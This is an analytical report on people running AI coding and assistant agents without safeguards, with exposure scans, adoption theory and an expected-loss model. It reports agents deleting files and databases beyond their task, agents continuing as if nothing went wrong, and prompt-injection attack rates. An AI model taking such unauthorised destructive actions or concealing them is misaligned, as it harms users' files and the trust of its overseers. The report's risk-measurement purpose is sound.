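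Differences in method probably explain some of the gaps between the counts. A person who set up three servers in a week could appear three times in Bitsight's total but only once in a single-day scan. The uncertainty had grown by March, when about 500,000 instances were facing the internet, according to reports cited in *ASTELD* (2026). That is about eight times the 63,070 that Censys confirmed at the end of the month. CyberDesserts writes that exposure had by then fallen sharply from a peak in February, although Censys's count is higher than that of any earlier scan in the table.

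Censys found that most of the exposed instances it saw still required a token. The token may offer little protection, since Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as one. SecurityScorecard's own page gives 35.4% as the share of instances that attackers could take over, while SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) gives 63% for the same company's research.

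### Inattention and appetite for risk

Whether OpenClaw accepts connections from other machines by default depends on how it is installed. SecurityScorecard blamed the default, saying that OpenClaw accepts connections from any network as soon as it is installed, according to SiliconANGLE. Techzine and Bitdefender repeat the claim. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* checked it against the program's code and found that an ordinary installation accepted only local connections, while the supplied configuration for Docker, a popular container system, let other machines connect. OpenClaw's own documentation, *Network exposure*, describes the same difference.

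People who followed the Docker instructions could therefore have exposed their agent without deciding to. Some had probably chosen a container to be cautious. The container would protect the files on their computer, but not the email account and other services they had connected to the agent.

Other users had to take extra steps to turn a safeguard off. Cruz describes someone who wants to reach their assistant from anywhere, so they rent a server and choose the setting that listens on every network. The browser then refuses the connection as insecure. To get past this, the user either turns on `allowInsecureAuth` or installs a second program that makes outside traffic look local. It's hard to turn on an option with "insecure" in its name through inattention alone, although someone following a video tutorial may not have thought about it for long. None of the scans separates these users from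 those unknowingly exposed by the Docker default, so the counts don't measure how many people like to take risks.

They don't measure unprotected configurations either. According to the *STRIKE Report Analysis*, SecurityScorecard found 45% of the instances on Alibaba Cloud and 24.5% on DigitalOcean, both of which rent out servers. A rented server is unlikely to hold anyone's photographs, so a deletion there might do little harm. The main danger is theft through the connected accounts. Nobody knows how many people had installed OpenClaw in total, so the share who had exposed it can't be calculated.

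The scans suggest that early users might also be at greater risk partly because they install an unfinished product, whether or not they are bolder than later users. Of the instances SecurityScorecard found, 78% ran versions from before the project took the name OpenClaw on 30 January, only ten days before the results came out. Cruz notes that those versions could run without authentication. Steinberger had warned that most non-technical people should not install it. But Bitsight recorded its largest daily jump, 177%, straight after Google searches for the name peaked, which suggests that many installed it because people were talking about it. People who install a tool for that reason are early users, but they don't fit the usual picture of an early adopter who knows the tools well.

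Users' complaints suggest the same weakness. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) classified security problems described in 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw. Access problems, such as exposed interfaces and overly broad permissions, were the largest group, at 35.3%.

### Why people run agents without safeguards

People usually turn safeguards off to save time. Willison (2025), in *Living dangerously with Claude*, says that Claude Code feels like a completely different product without permission prompts, because the user no longer has to follow every step. He left the agent to get a text-recognition model running on unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded in 40 minutes with three further messages from him while he had breakfast and worked on other things. He did two more projects like this in the same 48 hours, and would not otherwise have made any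 of the three a priority. People who weigh up the risk are comparing it with work that might never have got done. An interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of being faster.

This motive is stronger on harder tasks, because approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. Anthropic estimated that humans were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks run through its public API, compared with 67% on complex ones.

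Other users think the prompts don't protect them anyway. They reason that if requests arrive faster than anyone can read them, nothing is lost by no longer approving each one. An experiment by Anthropic supports their view, since human reviewers caught only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. But this is a reason to use a better safeguard, such as a sandbox, rather than none.

Trust in a particular agent also makes some people more willing to relax safeguards. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted from experience or reputation. That trust can be misplaced after a model update, as Lemos found when GPT-5.6 emptied his database. Some people remove a safeguard because it blocks their work, like the Codex users who turned on full access to get past the sandbox.

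### Why others call it reckless

In the same talk, Willison argued that nobody should ever run an agent this way on a machine that matters. The audience of Claude Code enthusiasts cheered his case for running agents this way, but not his case against it. His main worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. An agent that can read private data, take in text from strangers and send information out can be tricked into leaking that data. He recommends running the agent in a sandbox, preferably on someone else's computer, with strict control over its network connections.

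This danger varies greatly by model. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in full access, and 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models in `bypassPermissions`. Anthropic paid for the comparison, and the attacks had been tuned on an older Claude model, so the exact gap deserves some caution. An agent that resists these attacks can still make its own mistakes, like those that destroyed files in July.

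404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* quotes a security researcher, O'Reilly, who objects to giving an agent access to everything just because it's convenient. An agent that only needs to read code, for example, should not be able to change live servers. O'Reilly's position is milder than Willison's because it allows autonomy as long as the user first limits what the agent can reach. But a personal assistant like OpenClaw is useful largely because it can reach so much.

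Some AI safety researchers run coding agents with no restrictions on their own machines, and others in the field think this sets a bad example. The researchers usually reply that nothing catastrophic has happened so far and that the productivity gains are large, particularly for work they consider important. Some add that the disasters they worry about would come from far more capable systems, so the permission settings on one laptop today make no difference.

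The critics mostly accept that a lost folder is not a catastrophe, but they argue that an agent can steal data or run malicious code long before it could threaten the world. They say researchers should first decide how much they could tolerate losing, limit the agent to that, and then work as freely as they like. A container answers much of this objection, though some critics think one on the researcher's everyday machine is too weak because agents are becoming good at finding security flaws.

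Their best argument is that models improve every few months, but people rarely revisit a setting that has never caused them trouble. Someone who accepted Claude Code's warning about `bypassPermissions` while using last year's model sees no new warning when a more capable model replaces it.

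## How the user population changes as an agent spreads

The people using these settings change too. At the start of June 2026 Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, over six times as many as in February, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). About a fifth of them, roughly a million people, were knowledge workers, who mainly use it to produce things like reports, spreadsheets and contracts. That group alone was larger than the whole user base in February. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reported in *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) that the total had reached 20 million by late August. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found from OpenAI's usage data that growth in the first half of the year was fastest outside the original audience of software developers.

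A developer planning next year's tests needs to know whether later users will set up their agents the way the first users did. The best-known theory of how new products spread suggests that later users will be more cautious.

### Rogers's five categories

The sociologist Everett Rogers popularised the theory in his 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations*. Much of the early evidence came from farming, including Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross's research on how Iowa farmers took up hybrid seed corn. A few farmers tried the seed first, their neighbours watched the results, and most followed once they had heard enough from others they trusted.

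Rogers assumed that the times at which people adopt something roughly follow a bell curve. He divided the curve using the average adoption time and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the times are spread.

| Category | Time of adoption | Share of adopters | Rogers's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators | More than two standard deviations before the average | 2.5% | Venturesome |
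| Early adopters | Between two and one before | 13.5% | Respected |
| Early majority | Between one before and the average | 34% | Deliberate |
| Late majority | Between the average and one after | 34% | Sceptical |
| Laggards | More than one after | 16% | Traditional |

Suppose people adopt a product an average of five years after its launch, with a standard deviation of two years. The innovators are those who adopt it in the first year, and the early adopters follow in the next two. Anyone who waits more than seven years is a laggard.

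Rogers thought innovators needed a taste for risk, but also had to understand complicated technology, cope with uncertainty and have enough money to absorb the loss when an innovation failed. Early adopters were more careful, and their neighbours went to them for advice.

The part of Rogers's description about absorbing losses counts against the premise that early users choose riskier configurations, although the description is usually taken to support it. A spare machine or a good backup protects someone running an agent the way savings protect a wealthy farmer. A programmer who gives an agent full access but keeps every project on a remote server is venturesome in Rogers's sense, and might lose an afternoon to a mistaken deletion. If most innovators are like this, they will use full access more than later users do, but may not be in the unprotected configuration more often.

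### Criticisms of the categories

The boundaries between adopter groups are a convention, and Rogers himself regarded willingness to adopt as a continuous scale. The marketing writer Geoffrey Moore argued in *Crossing the Chasm* (1991) that a gap separates early adopters, who will put up with an unfinished product, from the early majority, who want one that already works for people like them. Rogers saw no evidence of such a gap. The disagreement matters for forecasting because users' habits could change abruptly when a product reaches the majority if Moore is right, but would change gradually if Rogers is.

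A more practical problem is that a developer can't sort users into these categories while an agent is still spreading, because the categories depend on how many people eventually adopt it. Innovators are the first 2.5% of adopters, so if Codex never grows beyond 20 million users, its innovators were the first 500,000. If it eventually reaches a billion, its innovators will be the first 25 million, including everyone who was using it in August 2026.

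The bell curve may also fit software badly. It makes sense when people learn about a product from one another, but a company can put an agent in front of millions of people in a day by adding it to an app they already have. OpenAI added Codex to the ChatGPT desktop app on the day it released GPT-5.6. In September Anthropic merged Cowork, its agent for office work, with ordinary chat on two of its paid plans (*Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*). Someone who comes across an agent this way has not shown any particular attitude to risk.

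People are more adventurous about some things than others. The first person in an office to try an agent may be slow to buy an electric car. The word "laggard" also implies that waiting is a failing, a bias that Rogers acknowledged in his field, but someone who won't give an agent access to the family photographs may have judged the product correctly.

### Measuring farmers' attitudes to risk

Researchers have tested the link between risk and adoption mostly on farmers. In *Time to Change What to Sow*, the economist Liu studied Bt cotton, which is genetically modified to produce a toxin against bollworm, the main cotton pest in China. The first farmer in the sample planted it in 1993, and the last did not try it until about a decade later, although Bt cotton gave higher yields and was no riskier than ordinary cotton.

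In 2006 Liu surveyed 320 farmers in four provinces and asked when they had first planted the seed. All but five then made 35 choices between pairs of lotteries, one of which was played for real money. One choice was between a 30% chance of 20 yuan (otherwise 5) and a 10% chance of 34 yuan (otherwise 2.5). In one series, the riskier lottery paid more with each choice, and the point at which a farmer switched to it showed how averse to risk they were. Another series included possible losses and measured loss aversion, which is how much more a loss weighs with someone than an equal gain.

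Farmers who were more averse to risk or to losses adopted later. Among farmers who had not yet adopted, one with a risk-aversion score of 1 (the average was 0.48) was 31% less likely to adopt at any given time than a risk-neutral one. An increase of one standard deviation in loss aversion lowered the probability by 12%.

These effects are real, but they would still leave many cautious people among the first adopters. Suppose half the farmers in a village were risk-neutral and half had a score of 1. With a 31% difference, the risk-neutral half would make up about 59% of the first adopters, and the cautious half would make up the other 41%.

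The result for risk aversion also has some weaknesses. Liu measured attitudes years after the farmers had adopted, and relied on their memory of when they had done so. In a statistical model that assumes less about how adoption speeds up over time, the effect of risk aversion kept its direction but was no longer statistically significant, though the effect of loss aversion still was.

Liu describes two other studies, neither of which measured when farmers adopted. Knight, Weir and Woldehanna (2003) sorted Ethiopian farmers by their answer to a hypothetical question and found that the risk-averse were less likely to have adopted new crops and inputs. Engle-Warnick, Escobal and Laszlo (2006) ran experiments with Peruvian farmers and found that risk aversion did not predict whether they planted modern varieties. Both studies grouped several innovations together, so a farmer might have declined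 a new crop because it didn't suit the land rather than because it was risky.

The first premise requires that bold people both adopt early and take fewer precautions afterwards. In *Risk preferences and pesticide use by cotton farmers in China*, Liu and Huang (2013) studied farmers who were already growing Bt cotton. More risk-averse farmers used more pesticide, which fits the premise if spraying is a precaution against losing the crop. More loss-averse farmers used less, possibly because pesticide can harm the person spraying it. So it is not obvious whether spraying more or less is the careful choice.

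### From cotton seed to software

Planting only Bt cotton raised a farmer's initial costs by at most five to ten days' wages, and farmers who were unsure could plant it on part of their land. Even so, caution seems to have delayed some of them for years. Installing an agent takes minutes and often costs nothing beyond an existing subscription, so cautious users have much less reason to wait. They can install it on the first day and leave the sandbox on.

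For an agent, then, the risky decision usually comes after adoption, when the user removes a safeguard. Attitudes to risk could strongly influence who turns on full access but have almost no effect on who installs the product first. If so, the farm studies would be a reasonable guide to people's behaviour but would not support the premise about early users.

A small trial is also less safe with an agent. A farmer could limit the risk of a new seed by sowing one field, but a user who gives an agent full access, even for one trivial task, puts everything it can reach at risk.

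In an earlier survey that Liu cites, 70 of 72 farmers who had not planted Bt cotton in its first year said they were unsure it would work. Liu's model predicts that cautious farmers will wait if they doubt the seed, but will adopt sooner if they trust it, because it protects them against a bad infestation. Early and late adopters therefore differ in how much risk they *believe* they are taking. If newcomers think of an agent as a slightly better chat window, even very cautious people have no reason to hesitate.

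### Why later users may be in more danger

On the rival view, the danger grows as an agent reaches people who know less about computers. A programmer who turns on full access usually knows that it is risky, but an office worker who clicks the same option to get rid of an error message may not realise that they are making a decision about their files, and so may see no reason to back them up first.

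Later users' files are often less protected. Programmers commonly keep code in Git and send copies to a remote server because their work requires it, but few people do this with tax returns, lecture notes or photographs. Programmers are also better able to spot a bad command while the agent is running, because they are more likely to know, for example, that `rm -rf` deletes files without asking for confirmation.

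Several things count against this view. Later users are less likely to know how to remove the safeguards, and they have less reason to because they run fewer long jobs. They also get a more finished product than the first users of OpenClaw and Claude Code did. Many ordinary computers also copy documents to a cloud service by default.

Knowledge doesn't reliably prevent losses either. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) relays an unconfirmed account of a developer who made a test copy of some files in September 2026 and told Claude Code to change only the copy. The copy apparently contained a Windows directory junction, a folder entry that leads to another location, and the agent followed it to the originals. It deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds, along with the local Git history. The developer had foreseen the danger and taken a sensible precaution,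 but the agent could reach the backup.

There appear to be no published figures comparing the backups of early and later users, though such figures would settle much of this dispute. The developer surveys described earlier cover only people who write software. For now, the rival view rests on plausible reasoning and a few cases.

### The law professor's notes

The best-known of these cases involves William Baude, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Chicago. In early November 2026, Baude asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026), the fullest account, reports that Claude deleted the final syllabus for his autumn 2026 course and his constitutional law notes from 2023. Claude found one incorrect page reference, between pages 484 and 485, but did not make the changes Baude wanted.

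Baude returned to a message from Claude that admitted the deletion and suggested looking in Dropbox, which syncs a folder between a computer and the cloud. Baude recovered everything. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (2026) reports that Baude published the story as a warning to others.

Nobody has published the configuration, so we can't tell whether this was a case of a non-programmer running an agent without safeguards. Cross notes that the model and interface are unknown, and so is the permission mode. The interface matters because Anthropic's products differ in how much of a computer they can reach. According to *What Happened to Cowork in Claude, and Why* (Jalloh, 2026), ordinary chat could not reach local files, Cowork could reach only folders the user had connected, and Claude Code in a terminal had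 no such boundary. Anthropic had merged Cowork into chat less than two months before, and *Two Claudes for One!* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) welcomed the change as the end of a confusing distinction. So Baude could have been using something that looked like a chat window, or deliberately opened a programmer's tool.

Limiting the agent to connected folders might not have helped, because the old notes and the new syllabus may have been in the same folder, and an agent with permission to edit one could then have deleted both. Approval prompts would have helped only if Baude had stayed at the desk.

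Dropbox worked as a backup because it keeps deleted files and earlier versions on its own servers for a limited time, and an agent that can only run commands on the laptop can't remove them. Synchronisation alone would not have protected the files, since Dropbox copies deletions to the cloud just as it copies edits. Baude's configuration therefore had some protection, whatever the permission mode.

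The case supports the rival view's claim that people outside software now give agents access to files they care about and let the agents work unsupervised. It doesn't show that these people lose more. Baude lost some time, while the developer with the test copy may have lost a project. It is also unknown how long Baude had been using Claude, so the professor could be an early user who is not a programmer.

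### A falling share and a rising number

Even if Rogers's picture is right and later users are more cautious, the danger does not necessarily shrink as an agent spreads. In this invented example, the share of users in the unprotected configuration falls by nine tenths while the product grows a hundredfold:

| Stage | Users | Unprotected share | Unprotected users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100,000 | 30% | 30,000 |
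| Middle | 1 million | 10% | 100,000 |
| Late | 10 million | 3% | 300,000 |

If one unprotected user in 10,000 loses their files each year, losses rise from three a year to 30 as the number of unprotected users grows from 30,000 to 300,000. To keep that number at 30,000, the developer would have to reduce the unprotected share of all users to 0.3%.

The number of unprotected users falls only when their share shrinks by a larger factor than the user base grows. If the user base doubles every year and the unprotected share drops by a fifth, the number of unprotected users still rises by 60% a year. It begins to fall once user growth slows to below 25% a year.

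Real agents have been growing much faster than that. Codex's weekly users roughly quadrupled between early June and late August 2026, although the later figure may include people using ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for documents. The unprotected share would have had to fall by three quarters over those roughly eleven weeks to keep the number of unprotected users steady. Claude Code may be nearer the turning point. 虎嗅网 cites estimates by TickerTrends, a data tracker, that Claude Code grew by 5.2% in the four weeks to 10 August, against 20.8% for Codex. At 5.2% growth, the number of unprotected users holds steady if their share falls by about 5% every four weeks. These estimates are rough, since OpenAI's own counts imply that Codex was growing several times faster than TickerTrends calculated.

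Proportionate testing gets worse as the agent spreads. Assume that unprotected users each run as many sessions as other users. Of 1,000 test sessions that mirror real use, 300 would be unprotected at the early stage and 30 at the late stage. If the model makes a ruinous mistake once in 1,000 sessions, the chance of seeing it in an unprotected test session falls from 26% to 3%, while the number of people exposed to it grows tenfold.

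The people in the tail also change. Even if all 30,000 of the original unprotected users carried on as before, they would make up only a tenth of the 300,000 at the late stage. A developer that built its tests around the first users' code projects and command-line tools would be testing for a small minority of the people at risk. The others might have a folder of contracts or 15 years of photographs. Testing on early users is therefore good advice only at the early stage. Later, the developer has to look for unprotected users across the whole user population.

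### How long the tail needs attention

In the example, the average user's chance of losing files has fallen by nine tenths. Someone deciding whether to install the agent should care about that figure, but the developer is responsible for the total losses, which have grown tenfold. The developer also has a hundred times as many users, and probably far more money for testing. If the testing budget grew in line with the user base, unprotected configurations could get a tenth of their former share and still receive ten times as much money, which would keep up with the losses.

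The mistake rate could also fall. If a model deleted the wrong folder a tenth as often, the 30 losses a year would fall back to three. But a developer cannot assume that the rate will keep improving, because GPT-5.6 Sol took severe unauthorised actions more often than the model before it. To estimate losses, a developer needs the number of users, as well as the mistake rate and typical damage in each configuration.

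Each new model also reaches more people on its first day. 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* reports that weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work passed 8 million within days of GPT-5.6's general release, and that their usage rose 2.5-fold in a week. A mistake that OpenAI's tests had missed could therefore reach millions of people before anyone reported it, many of whom had only just started using an agent. When Codex had fewer than a million users, the same mistake would have reached far fewer people, mostly programmers.

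As growth slows, the average user becomes more experienced. In Anthropic's figures, auto-approval is more common among users with more sessions. If this is because people change their habits as they gain experience, the unprotected share could start rising again as the user base levels off. A developer who had stopped testing for unprotected users when their share reached 3% would have no reason to notice the rise.

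## Estimating where the losses fall

To notice a rise like that, a developer has to record which configurations people use and estimate the losses from mistakes in each. Harnesses already log much of the necessary data, but a developer can hardly tell from the logs whether a user has a working backup, and the estimate depends heavily on that.

### What to record for each session

Every command passes through the harness, so it can observe most of the configuration.

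| What to record | How the harness can find out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Permission mode | Log the starting mode and every change | Broad rules, such as one that allows all Python commands |
| Sandbox | Log whether each command ran inside it | Personal folders the user has opened to the sandbox |
| Type of machine | Look for signs of a container or rented server | Personal files shared with a container |
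| Reachable credentials | Check whether the usual key and password files are readable, without opening them | What the keys unlock, such as a live database |
| Version control | Check for Git, unsaved changes and a remote copy | Files outside the project |
| Deletions outside the project | Count them from changes to the file system | Whether the user wanted the files gone |
| Usable backup | Look for backup software and its last run | Whether the user could restore the files |

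*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of the 207 that involved actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% reached beyond the project folder, so deletions outside that folder should be recorded in a separate field. The harness has to monitor the file system to detect deletions, because searching the agent's commands for `rm` would miss a deletion by Python's `os.remove`. The agent's own messages are a poor substitute, since in 68% of the reports that describe its reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

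The harness can check on the user's machine whether each deleted file was inside the project, then send the developer only a count, without file names.

Current products record some of these fields, but the developer often doesn't receive them. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists a log event that records the sandbox and approval policy of each Codex conversation, but Codex sends these logs only to a destination the user sets up. By default, OpenAI receives anonymous metrics, including whether the project folder is in Git, how users answer approval requests and how often they undo something. The metrics show that the agent used the shell, but not which command it ran.

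Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes similar logs that an organisation can collect from its own Claude Code users. They include each change of permission mode and the source of each approval. The source `config` covers commands that the permission mode let through, commands that matched a user's rule, and harmless tools, so the number of automatic approvals is a poor measure of risk. An organisation can also log the address of a project's remote repository, which suggests that a copy exists elsewhere, but Anthropic's own telemetry drops that field. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, its telemetry also contains no code or file paths. This protects users, but Anthropic would need an extra field to identify deletions in the home folder.

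The conversations could fill some gaps. In its study of expertise, Anthropic had a model infer users' occupations from transcripts, which worked in about 70% of sessions. More than 90% of the sessions the model labelled as creating or changing code also showed code changes in the telemetry. A similar classifier could probably infer from folder names whether an agent was running on a Mac or in a container, but it couldn't detect an unplugged backup drive.

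### Finding out about backups

A harness can check for signs of a backup, such as when Time Machine last ran on a Mac. This doesn't prove that the user could recover a particular file, or that the backup is out of the agent's reach. Git is also an unreliable sign. It skips files set to be ignored, which Zhong and colleagues note are often the sensitive or large ones, and the agent can delete the local history.

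The developer could ask users instead, using Claude Code's satisfaction survey as a model. Anthropic at first records only the user's rating, then may ask for the transcript, which it uploads only if the user agrees. A developer could likewise ask a random sample of people who switch to full access whether they have restored a file in the past year. With their permission, the harness could also check their backup settings and send back a yes or no.

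Even a yes-or-no answer carries a privacy risk, since a list of accounts that run agents with full access and no backup would be useful to an extortionist. The developer could store the answers without account names, but then couldn't link them to later losses. Sharing transcripts carries a greater risk. Anthropic removes recognisable keys from the transcripts it receives, but uploads source code and file contents unchanged.

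Another option is randomised response, a survey method that hides each person's true answer. The harness asks the user to toss a coin privately, to answer "no backup" if it lands heads, and to tell the truth if it lands tails. If 62.5% answer "no backup", about 50 points come from users who tossed heads and the other 12.5 from the half who told the truth, so about 25% of users have no backup. Nobody can tell which users these are. At that rate, the developer needs about five times as many answers as a direct question would need for the same precision.

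Any survey may undercount people without working backups. People who have backups may be more willing to answer questions about them, and people who have never tested a backup may believe that it works when it doesn't.

### The expected-loss formula

For each configuration, the developer multiplies the number of sessions by the chance of a destructive error in a session and by the average loss that the user cannot recover. Adding up the results gives the expected loss:

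Expected loss = Σ (sessions × chance of a destructive error × average unrecoverable loss)

The table applies the formula to one million sessions, with invented numbers. It measures losses in hours of work needed to recreate what the user can't restore.

| Configuration | Sessions | Errors per million sessions | Expected errors | Hours lost per error | Expected hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
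| Sandboxed | 800,000 | 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 |
| Full access with backups | 150,000 | 20 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Full access without backups | 50,000 | 20 | 1 | 300 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 4.8 | | 319 |

Full access without backups accounts for 5% of sessions and about 94% of the hours lost. The agent makes mistakes equally often in both full-access groups, and most of its mistakes happen to people who have backups. If everyone with full access had backups, the expected loss would fall from 319 hours to 24.

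Hours of lost work are a reasonable measure for code but a bad one for photographs, which no amount of work can recreate. Even for code, the hours can be hard to establish. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, a 2026 analysis of reported coding-agent failures, describes an agent that deleted 3,421 lines of working code during an eight-hour session and counts this as more than eight hours of lost human effort. But the lines could have taken weeks to write, or the developer might have restored them from Git in a minute.

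Leaked passwords need a separate calculation because a backup can't undo a leak. Suppose agents leaked passwords at the same rate per session in both full-access groups, with the same average damage per leak. The group with backups would lose three times as much as the group without them, because it runs three times as many sessions. A developer who looked only at deletions would therefore focus on the wrong group for leaks.

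### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time, to a quarter of its value in the example and then to four times it. Each cell gives the total hours lost and the share from full access without backups.

| Input | A quarter | Four times |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate under full access (20 per million) | 83 hours, 91% | 1,264 hours, 95% |
| Hours lost per error without backups (300) | 94 hours, 80% | 1,219 hours, 98% |
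| Share of full-access sessions without backups (25%) | 98 hours, 77% | 1,204 hours, almost 100% |
| Error rate in the sandbox (1 per million) | 316 hours, 95% | 331 hours, 91% |

The sandbox error rate has little effect on the total, although it applies to 80% of sessions. Each of the other three inputs changes the total by a factor of three to four, but no single one changes which group has the largest share of losses, the unprotected group. Errors in two inputs together could change that. If only 6.25% of full-access sessions lacked backups and the average loss in those sessions was 75 hours, the unprotected group's share would fall to 45%.

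The estimate is also sensitive to backup failures. If one in ten of the 150,000 sessions with backups had an unusable one, that group would lose about 104 hours instead of 15.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to combine such uncertainties. The analyst gives each quantity a central value and an uncertainty factor *u*, chosen so that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between the central value divided by *u* and the central value multiplied by *u*. If the developer gives the unprotected group's sessions, error rate and hours per error a factor of four each, and the uncertainties are independent, their product has a factor of about 11. The 95% range around the group's estimated 300 hours is then about 27 to 3,300 hours.

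That range is so wide that a developer should hesitate to publish a total. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when experts' plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100, and this one spans a factor of about 120. The ranking is more certain, since even 27 hours exceeds the 19 hours expected in the other two groups combined.

A few very large losses can dominate the average. Suppose nine victims in ten lose 20 hours each and the tenth loses 2,820, which also averages 300. A developer who interviewed ten victims would have a 35% chance of meeting none who lost 2,820 hours. If that happened, the developer would estimate the average at 20 hours and the unprotected group's share at only 51%.

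The error rate also varies widely between situations. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated ten destructive incidents and ran them unattended in Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and in Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. One incident, a deletion involving placeholder files, recurred in every session with both products. In the other nine, neither product caused harm in any of its 27 sessions, though a harm rate of one in ten could produce that result by chance. An average of 20 errors per million sessions may therefore combine a few situations in which the agent nearly always fails with many in which it almost never does. To estimate the average, the developer needs to know how often the dangerous situations arise in real use.

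Studies of real sessions can help measure common faults, but they are still too small to measure rare ones. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 sessions. At a rate of 20 destructive errors per million sessions, a sample of that size would contain 0.4 on average, even if every session ran with full access.

Near misses provide more data. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates the chance of a failure from the chance that it causes harm, and proposes logging failures that a safeguard catches before they take effect. Suppose the model attempts a destructive deletion in 20 of every million sessions, whatever the configuration. It would make 16 attempts in the example's 800,000 sandboxed sessions, and the sandbox would block about 15. The developer would expect one error in the 50,000 unprotected sessions and have a 37% chance of seeing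 none. The blocked attempts would give a much better estimate of how often the model makes this mistake, provided the model behaves the same way under full access.

### Sessions missing from the data

Claude Code and Codex users can turn off telemetry with a single setting. Those who do may be unusually careful, or they may be experienced users who change a lot of settings, including the permission mode. If the million sessions in the example left out another 250,000 from people who had opted out, and 20% of those ran unprotected, the unprotected group would grow by 50,000 sessions. The opted-out sessions would then be a fifth of all sessions but account for half of the losses in the unprotected group, and the developer would see none of those losses.

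Many business customers are missing too, because Anthropic turns off Claude Code's telemetry by default for companies that reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex or Microsoft Foundry. The desktop app still sends Anthropic some product analytics by default, even through these clouds. Companies may have better backups than individuals, so leaving them out could make the unprotected share look too high. But a company's agent may also be able to reach a live database whose loss would set the company back far more than 300 hours.

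Surveys fill part of this gap. Anthropic runs its satisfaction survey whichever cloud the customer uses, but manually turning off telemetry also turns off the survey.

The formula is hard to apply to traffic through the API, the interface that lets other companies' software call the model, because this traffic arrives as separate requests. Anthropic has no reliable way to link them into sessions, according to jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, a summary of Anthropic's autonomy study. Anthropic found that 0.8% of the actions requested through its public API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Users usually want these actions, so this figure can't stand in for the error rate. Anthropic also left non-interactive use out of its study of expertise, though it describes such use as a substantial share of activity.

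With third-party harnesses such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot, the model's developer may receive the requests but not the permission rules, which the harness applies on the user's machine. These two products account for 65 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. To include these products in the estimate, the developer would need their makers to share session counts by configuration.

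### Losses that go unreported

Some users don't notice a loss. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues could classify, 10% of users found out later and 8% never did. Most of that 8% were cases of stolen credentials that security researchers had described. Other users notice but recover their files and never mention it.

Unequal reporting can make error rates look different across configurations when they are the same. Suppose 100 million sessions divide in the same proportions as in the example. Under full access, the agent makes 300 destructive errors among people with backups and 100 among people without. If people with backups report 5% of these errors and people without report 50%, the developer receives 15 reports from the first group and 50 from the second. Dividing by the number of sessions gives one reported error per million with backups and ten per million without, although the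 true rate is 20 per million in both groups.

Mandatory reporting is unlikely to correct this soon. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the rules in force in May 2026 covered only certain kinds of AI system or very large harms, so they probably wouldn't apply to a wiped laptop. Developers keep fuller records, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders can't analyse reports that stay inside a company.

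Public incident databases mostly record what the press covers. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that these databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the press favours surprising or controversial cases. The number of articles attached to an incident is also a poor guide to its importance, because one person often submits most of them. One such contributor described stopping when new articles added nothing interesting or time ran out.

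Coverage can also grow without any new victims. After the July deletions, *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли* (Сизов, 2026), for Ukrainian readers, and *大模型安全拉响警报* (李, 2026), for Chinese readers, quoted the same three posts by Shumer, Lemos and Kudish.

### Why incident counts cannot rank configurations

The July deletions are one incident in the OECD's monitor but have two entries in the AI Incident Database. Such counts also don't measure the size of a loss, so Kudish's recovered files would count as much as Lemos's database.

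A reliable count would still need to be compared with exposure, meaning the number of sessions in which the loss could have happened. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count mixes together how often people use a system, how often it causes harm and how often anyone reports the harm. Zhong and colleagues found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of their 290 reports, or 28%. As with the July deletions, what this implies depends on how common the setting was:

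| Share of sessions with automatic approval | Reports per session, compared with other sessions |
|---|---|
| 5% | 7.2 times as many |
| 25% | 1.1 times as many |
| 50% | 0.4 times as many |

The same 80 reports could make automatic approval look very dangerous, almost irrelevant or even protective. Anthropic's figure of 25% for sessions that start in `bypassPermissions` can't settle the matter, because it describes one product in June 2026. The full set of reports covers 13 products between February 2024 and March 2026, and 83 of those reports describe flaws that had not demonstrably harmed anyone. Comparing products has the same problem. Zhong and colleagues have 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex, but the difference could simply mean that more people used Claude Code or reported its faults.

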